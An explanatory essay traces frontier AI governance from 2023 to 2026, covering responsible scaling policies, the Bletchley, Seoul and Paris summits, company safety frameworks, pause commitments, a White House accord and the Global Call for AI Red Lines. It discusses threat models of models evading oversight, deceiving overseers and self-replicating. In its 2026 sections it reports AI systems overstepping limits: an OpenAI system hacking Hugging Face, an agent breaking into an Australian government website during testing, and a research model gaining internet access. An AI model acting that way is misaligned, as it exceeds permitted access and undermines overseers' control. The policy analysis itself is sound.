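# How the frontier AI governance debate moved from voluntary thresholds to calls for red lines, 2023–2025

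## How voluntary risk thresholds worked, from company policies to the Seoul summit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Such models learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. Between 2023 and 2025, governments, scientists and the few companies that build frontier models argued about who should decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

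The debate was mostly about severe risks. A model might help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon, or help attackers break into computer systems. People might also lose control of a model if it pursued goals its makers never intended and evaded their attempts to stop it. Participants at the first international summit on AI safety, in November 2023, thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made weapons design and cyberattacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers, according to the discussion notes in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They worried less about losing control of existing models, which needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans, but they did not think the evidence ruled out an existential threat from later ones.

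AI policy had to address a danger that many people expected but nobody could yet measure well. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training larger models. Some people who shared this concern instead sought a commitment that a company could make immediately, and that would require it to stop work only if tests showed that the danger was emerging.

### The responsible scaling policy

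The fullest early account of that promise is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by METR, a research non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR credited much of the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano. In a responsible scaling policy, a company states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improved.

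An RSP starts with limits, which are observations that would show a model is, or quite possibly is, unsafe to scale further. Scaling here covers any increase in capability, whether from more computing power or from better tools and techniques. For biological weapons, one of METR's examples, the limit might be a model's ability to guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work.

Next, the company works out which protections would make such a model safe to have. METR thought the company had to stop users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, and stop thieves from copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions.

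Evaluation means testing promptly enough to catch the ability as it emerges. Response is what the company does when a test finds the ability. If it cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and develops no further models with that ability until its security is adequate. The last component, accountability, gives outsiders reason to believe the company will do the rest. It includes ways to check that the company is keeping to its policy, room for critics, and some guard against the company rewriting the policy hastily or in private.

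METR's other example was autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles outside the laboratory. Strong security was again the first requirement, and a company without it might have to confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause development. For abilities that could cause human extinction, METR thought adequate protection might need scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. An RSP might then commit the company to an indefinite pause.

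People could accept this bargain even if they disagreed about the danger. Those who feared catastrophe would get a halt if dangerous abilities appeared, and those who thought the fear overblown would lose little if none appeared. But the bargain depended entirely on the tests, and METR admitted that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new. It could not promise timely warnings without constant false alarms.

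METR also allowed for an escape clause. A developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the state that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### Anthropic's first policy

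Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, had put the idea into practice a week earlier with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September 2023. Its commitments covered only catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but knowledge still too unreliable, or too easy to find with a search engine, to raise the risk much. ASL-3 was the important constraint, and the company thought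 it might become relevant within a year or two. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained any ASL-3 model.

A model would move up to ASL-3 if Anthropic found that access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of that baseline so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. A model would also move up if it reached a 50% success rate on tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication.

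Anthropic also counted any ability that someone could draw out of the model with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore could not keep it out of ASL-3, because those refusals are cheap to remove.

Anthropic promised that before training a model at that level, it would have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised that before deploying such a model, it would have world-class experts spend dozens of hours per topic trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and would release it only if they failed.

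Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that converts improvements in training technique into the extra computing power they are worth. It would also test every three months, in case better tools had made an existing model more capable. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that if models first failed the tests at some level of effective compute, C, the danger would begin at 6C. A model tested just below C would pass. It would fail the next test, just below 4C, and its effective compute would still have to grow by half to reach the danger point. Anthropic could follow the fourfold rule exactly, but the sixfold buffer was a target, and hitting it required knowing where the danger began.

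If a test indicated that a model had reached ASL-3, Anthropic could continue training only if the ASL-3 security measures were ready. Otherwise, it promised to pause training and check whether the result was a false positive. If it was, Anthropic would improve the tests and amend the policy before resuming; if not, it would wait until the protections were in place. If a model had already passed the level, the company would lock down access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic described this commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

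Anthropic wrote the rules, ran most of the tests and judged the results. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company had set up to help choose its directors. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that it has done so repeatedly. Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. It promised to publish test results where possible, but no outsider could order a pause.

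### "Pauses done right" or "risk management done wrong"

ASL-3 is a capability threshold, a level of ability that a model crosses by passing tests. A risk threshold is a level of harm that people refuse to accept, ideally stated as both a probability and a severity, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A weaker model that anybody can download and modify may carry more risk than a very capable one behind excellent safeguards. Anthropic had specified the severity of a catastrophe but not a probability, and in October 2023 that omission became the centre of a public dispute among people who mostly agreed that AI might be extremely dangerous.

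Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and that an RSP can include that condition. In his view, companies give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they would agree now to limits that might bind later. Governments could then require other companies to do what most already did.

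Hubinger also argued that, with enough careful work, testers could reliably establish whether a model could do something dangerous. A critic replied that new ways of drawing out models' abilities kept appearing unexpectedly, and Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated the point. Others objected that a company that pauses until it feels safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume as it did to race.

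Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards and studied safety rules in other dangerous industries, called RSPs "risk management done wrong". He pointed out that the American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to have a calculated core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant one chance in 10, 100 or 1,000. Without a number, he argued, nobody could later tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

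Campos made the same complaint about an ARC Evals proposal to draw the line where most people with a life sciences degree, using the AI, could match specialists at developing a biological weapon. He asked why the threshold should be most of them, and whether a tenth would be acceptable. He also found no systematic search for unanticipated dangers, and he believed that METR's exception for companies with reckless rivals would nullify the commitments, because every company considers itself one of the responsible ones.

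Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported estimates above 1% and as high as 5%. He argued that "catastrophic scaling" would be the honest name for a policy that lets a company run such a system once it has taken the listed precautions. The poll was informal, and he did not report how many people he had asked. He proposed a better one, in which an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate the chances of theft, misuse and accident, and would publish its methods.

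Even defenders of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) made significant concessions. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano guessed that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, but accepted that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction could not reasonably call itself responsible. He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 tests would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". In the discussion that followed, he said the tenfold figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI. Another participant thought the reduction would be closer to a factor of 1.25.

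All these numbers are personal judgements, and the gap between 10 and 1.25 reflects how little anyone knew. The actual measurements were much narrower. Anthropic and outside testers had tested models similar to Claude 2 for biological knowledge and autonomy, and the results fell below ASL-3.

Christiano also denied that RSPs could replace regulation. He wrote that not all companies would adopt them, that nobody would oversee them adequately, and that the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. He favoured them because he believed they made effective laws more likely. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months promoting RSPs and who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, agreed. He would have wanted an immediate global pause if everyone had shared his view of the danger. Since they did not, he saw RSPs as a chance for wide agreement that some conditions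 would justify stopping. METR edited its post on 26 October to make clear that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

Campos was right that a company can hardly fail a standard that contains no number. His remedy was harder to apply to language models than to nuclear reactors, because engineers understand how reactors fail and nobody understood language models nearly so well. A risk threshold written in 2023 would have relied on much the same guesswork as his poll. But leaving out the number did not remove the guesswork, because under an RSP the company still decided how much danger to accept when it chose its tests.

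### The Bletchley summit

The British government had already taken up the idea. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices, and on 27 October 2023 leading AI companies published safety policies at the government's request. Five days later, ministers, company executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They also committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies in their own countries. The declaration sets no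 thresholds or binding duties, and it explicitly allows national approaches to differ. Its value was that China and the United States endorsed the same description of the problem.

A smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further on testing, agreeing with leading AI companies that models should be externally evaluated before and after deployment, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this group. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of the testing. The participants did not agree on how bad a result would have to be to keep a model off the market.

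The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "more ambitious policies" that participants put off to later summits. Several participants suggested giving voluntary commitments a legal footing in due course. Another proposal was that governments might presume some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, with capability thresholds serving as gates before deployment. In a session on loss of control, participants raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development. In the session on responsible scaling, which the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan chaired, they concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and that governments still needed to regulate.

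### What the companies and countries promised in Seoul

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, two months after Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing. On the opening day, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Eight months after one company introduced the RSP as an experiment, the approach had become something like an industry norm.

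In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company had chosen them, and give specific examples. It would also describe what the company planned to do if a model reached a threshold. The company would continue only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

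A definition at the end of the Seoul text allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The word "intolerable" suggests a risk threshold, and the companies agreed to consider the risk that remains after safeguards. However, a company could satisfy the wording with a capability threshold like ASL-3 and never state a probability, so Campos's objection still applied.

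The companies set the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The companies also assess whether a model has crossed one. They promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public take part in checking, so a framework that gives outsiders no role would still comply. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They may change their approach if they publish the reasons, and they face no penalty for breaking any of these commitments.

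The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU said in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without adequate safeguards. They described two such dangers, a model that gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons and a model that evaded human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating itself without permission. They did not include cyberattacks, which had been prominent at Bletchley. China took part in the discussions, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

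That press release presents the statement as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers had signed a weaker plan, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The ministers also referred to "severe" risks, whereas the companies had referred to "intolerable" ones. Governments would try to define how large a danger had to be to count as severe, but each company would still decide whether a severe risk was intolerable and therefore a reason to stop.

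| Arrangement | Who set the threshold | Who checked | What followed a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic, with advice from ARC Evals | Anthropic, reporting to its board and trust | A pause until protections were ready |
| Bletchley testing plan, November 2023 | Nobody | Companies and external evaluators | Nothing agreed |
| Company commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" | Each company, with outsiders optional | The company's own procedure; in the extreme, no development or deployment |
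| Ministerial statement, Seoul, May 2024 | Governments planned to develop proposals | Nobody named, though governments would promote external evaluation | Nothing agreed |

In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist leading an international report on AI safety, welcomed the company commitments but said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was pleased that so many companies had agreed to set out "red lines", by which she meant points beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". A company could still cross such a line if it judged its own safeguards adequate.

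## The 2025 Paris summit and the record of the company pledges

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. At the previous summit, in Seoul, the companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris meeting, and ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds by then.

Anne Bouverot, the French special envoy for AI, had said the summit should "move to concrete actions" rather than collect more voluntary commitments. In *AI risk thresholds*, Bengüsü Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, described what those actions could be. Governments would agree that the world needed common thresholds and adopt interim ones immediately. These would combine a ceiling on the computing power used in training with three warning signs: a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents, to replicate itself, and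 to alter and improve its own code. Experts would later quantify the warning signs where they could. Each country would also create a regulator by the end of 2025 to make companies comply.

Özcan argued that regulators in radiology and food safety already set provisional limits by expert consensus when data are scarce. Under the proposal, governments would choose the thresholds, which addressed half of Campos's complaint about company policies, but the first thresholds would still not include a probability of harm.

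### What the summit delivered

The French agenda was much wider than safety. The hosts invited almost 100 countries and over a thousand representatives of business and civil society, according to a French background text carried by IEU Monitoring (2025). The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) describes how President Emmanuel Macron promoted innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and wider access to AI. The organisers also hoped to attract money to European AI companies, which were competing with much larger American and Chinese rivals, according to the Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

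The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, reflects those aims. Its six priorities include reducing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, and steering AI to benefit jobs. In its fullest reference to the earlier summits, a single sentence, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They set no thresholds and no date for proposing any, and they did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

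The Paris summit did produce action on other subjects. Founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI, and governments backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. The French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a group of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, that would try to reduce AI's environmental damage.

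The Canadian copy of the Paris summit statement lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. About half as many countries had signed at Bletchley. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and Britain, which started the summit series, refused to sign.

Britain's stated objection was that the text was too weak. In a July letter to a fellow peer, Baroness Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the United States, a Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US" and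 cited the national interest (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*).

The Law Gazette reported that the American government gave no reasons, and suggested that the two refusals had contrary motives. The best evidence of the American view is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American companies. He also said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about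 safety", a line also quoted in Associated Press' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025).

Vance's examples of bad regulation included two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. His complaint about their cost to small firms has little bearing on a threshold that only a handful of very large developers could reach.

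### Missed opportunity or welcome change

A presenter on NPR, the American public broadcaster, said the summits were "becoming less and less about safety" in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025). Many people who had worked on the Seoul commitments were dismayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted governments to treat the risks with more urgency, because he expected extremely capable systems within a few years.

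Others thought the change of subject was overdue. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green shared the disappointment about governance but welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' focus on safety. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the vice president for rejecting precautionary regulation in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*.

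The hosts had a reasonable case for discussing access and employment, which matter to many countries that will never build a frontier model, but governments could have discussed them without abandoning the work on thresholds. The ministers in Seoul had set themselves one specific task, to finish that work before Paris, and the final Paris statement does not mention it. After February 2025, the companies' own frameworks were the main part of the Seoul plan that survived.

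### What the companies published

Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed those frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from SaferAI, which Campos founded. They found twelve to score, but sixteen companies had signed on the first day in Seoul and a few joined later, so some signatories had published nothing the reviewers could assess.

The reviewers applied 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Most companies had set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, and most had not specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

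SaferAI had argued for this kind of standard from the start, so the low percentages partly measure how far AI companies are from the practices of nuclear engineers. A reader who thinks those practices suit AI badly can discount the scores, but the missing numbers and pause conditions are harder to dismiss because, under the Seoul text, companies were supposed to set thresholds and describe what would happen when a model reached one.

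In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025) reached a similar view without scoring the companies. They welcomed the frameworks that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others had released, but found that the companies covered different risks, explained their methods vaguely and faced no "real external accountability".

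The same researchers reported two cases in which a threshold had changed what a company did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, including defences against theft of the model's weights. The company's tests had found substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. Two months earlier, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the full threshold within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

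Neither company stopped, but a responsible scaling policy requires stopping only if the protections are not ready. Both companies did more than they might have done without a policy. Newman and colleagues nevertheless found it "chilling" that Google alone had set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and chosen the response. They wanted governments, universities and public-interest groups to help set and check the thresholds. They also thought a company's plan for an intolerable risk had to include not releasing the model.

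### What the experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in August 2025, shows how widely specialists shared that wish. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, before the Paris summit. Of those invited, 268 belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. The survey was started by 166 people and finished by 116, who rated their agreement with up to 98 statements on a five-point scale.

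The questionnaire distinguished two ideas that the Seoul commitments had conflated. It defined a capability threshold by both a model's abilities and the adequacy of its safeguards, and a red line as an ability that would be unacceptable "regardless of mitigations". Under these definitions, a company could continue past a capability threshold by improving its security, but not past a red line.

Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also worried about conflicts of interest, and about companies underestimating a risk, deliberately or not, and so staying below the threshold.

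Participants agreed much less on what a company should do after breaching a threshold. Most thought it should disclose the breach publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on any further measures. They also disagreed about the role of training compute, the amount of computing power used to build a model. Training compute is easy to measure, but developers can game it, and it is an imperfect guide to danger.

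Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good tool, and they acknowledged that their questions may have implied that they were. Some participants raised doubts anyway, because nobody had reliable methods for estimating the risks. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts disliked leaving the decision to companies, but it only weakly suggests that they had a better threshold ready.

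### What happened to the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued in the rewritten policy that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

METR had allowed this argument in 2023 only as grounds for an emergency exception, and Campos had warned that even that exception would nullify the commitments. Anthropic used the argument to remove the commitment itself.

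On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as evidence. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

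Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would not make the world safer, and a long list of signatures cannot settle that question. But the company's 2023 promise was valuable because it let outsiders know in advance when the company would stop. A promise to stop only if rivals do is much weaker, even if the reasoning behind it is sound.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The news site Axios reported the pause alongside an overhaul of the company's rules in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, explaining in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

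The record of that summer also suggests that incidents prompted the latest push for safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the push to an OpenAI system's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months earlier. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026).

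Under a responsible scaling policy, tests are supposed to give warning before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's September pause came after a containment failure, and the stricter rules came after the pause. Those precautions are substantial. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause also shows that a company can halt despite commercial pressure, although it lasted less than two weeks and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

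By then the American government had forced a halt of its own. In June 2026 it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, and worked with the company on security before they returned, Fortune (2026) reported. In August the government and the companies reviewed a framework for evaluating new models, but the government did not publish it, so outsiders could not read and criticize it as they had the companies' thresholds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

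### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second pause, President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to consider the results.

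The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and prevent it from hacking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but Trump had promised earlier the same day never to stifle the technology's growth.

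Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a television interviewer that day that his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". None of the accord's steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe requires any company to do the same. The accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments on outside checking, which each company had been free to omit, but weaker on limits. An auditor can report that a company's controls work even if no one has decided what level of danger should stop the company.

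In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the commitment in many ways a positive move towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm.

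The companies have since accepted some deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

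## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and what governments have done since

In March 2024, two months before the companies made their pledges in Seoul, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on five things that no AI system should do. The meeting belonged to a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another winner of the Turing Award. The scientists wanted no AI system to:

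- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood of doing any of these things.

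The other red lines depend on the fifth, because a model that hid its abilities would pass every test for crossing them. The scientists had no power over any company. Eighteen months later, a much larger coalition asked governments to use their power over companies.

### What the signatories asked for

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, the think tank The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the campaign's launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and two former presidents, Mary Robinson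 of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. By July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the call as individuals, but their employers are not on the list of organisations. The list does include Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai.

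The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The call does not list any red lines. The organisers give examples in an FAQ, but stress that the campaign does not endorse any of them in particular.

Some of the examples would ban uses of AI, forbidding people and organisations to hand nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, use AI for mass surveillance, or deploy a chatbot that passes itself off as human. Others would ban behaviours, meaning things an AI system is able to do. These cover systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. Governments can enforce a ban on uses largely as they enforce other laws, by punishing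 whoever breaks it, but a ban on behaviours is harder to enforce because somebody has to find out what a model can do before it does it.

The organisers propose three layers of enforcement. A treaty would set the same rules everywhere, so companies could not escape them by moving to another country. National regulators would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that companies and countries were complying.

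### Why they wanted prohibitions

The organisers believe that delay will make an agreement harder to reach and less useful. They cite forecasts that AI could become able to spread across the internet by itself as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. In July 2026, a scientific panel set up by the UN made the related argument that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, had both signed the Global Call, so its report is weak independent support.

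Their second reason is competition. If one country restricts its developers, the work may move to another. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral promise to pause shows that companies face the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". One of them was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had also signed the Global Call. The employees thought the world did not yet have ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not ask for prohibitions.

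The organisers also argue that rival states can at least agree on red lines, since even enemies want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. As evidence, they report that six workshops in five countries, attended by officials and researchers, all arrived at the same six areas of concern: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is reasonable evidence of shared concerns among people who attend workshops on red lines, but it doesn't show whether their governments would accept the same limits or let foreign inspectors check compliance.

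### How well the treaty precedents fit

To show that such agreements are possible, the organisers list treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, the ozone layer and the high seas, along with a UN declaration on human cloning.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for the agreement that the Global Call for AI Red Lines seeks. It bans a whole class of weapons, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But diplomats spent over a decade negotiating it, whereas the Call allowed 15 months. Inspectors can also weigh chemicals, and there is no comparable way to measure a model's abilities. The Biological Weapons Convention took less time to negotiate, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

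Other items on the list are weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so it did not ban them for everyone. The cloning declaration is not binding, and the General Assembly adopted it by only 84 votes to 34.

Smaller countries can write binding law without the great powers, as the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons show, but doing so would achieve much less for AI. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the activity it was meant to control. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

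The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent. Governments agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. A small number of companies made most of these chemicals, as is the case with frontier AI. But those companies could sell substitutes, while a company told not to build its most capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.

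### What would change for OpenAI's cyber rule

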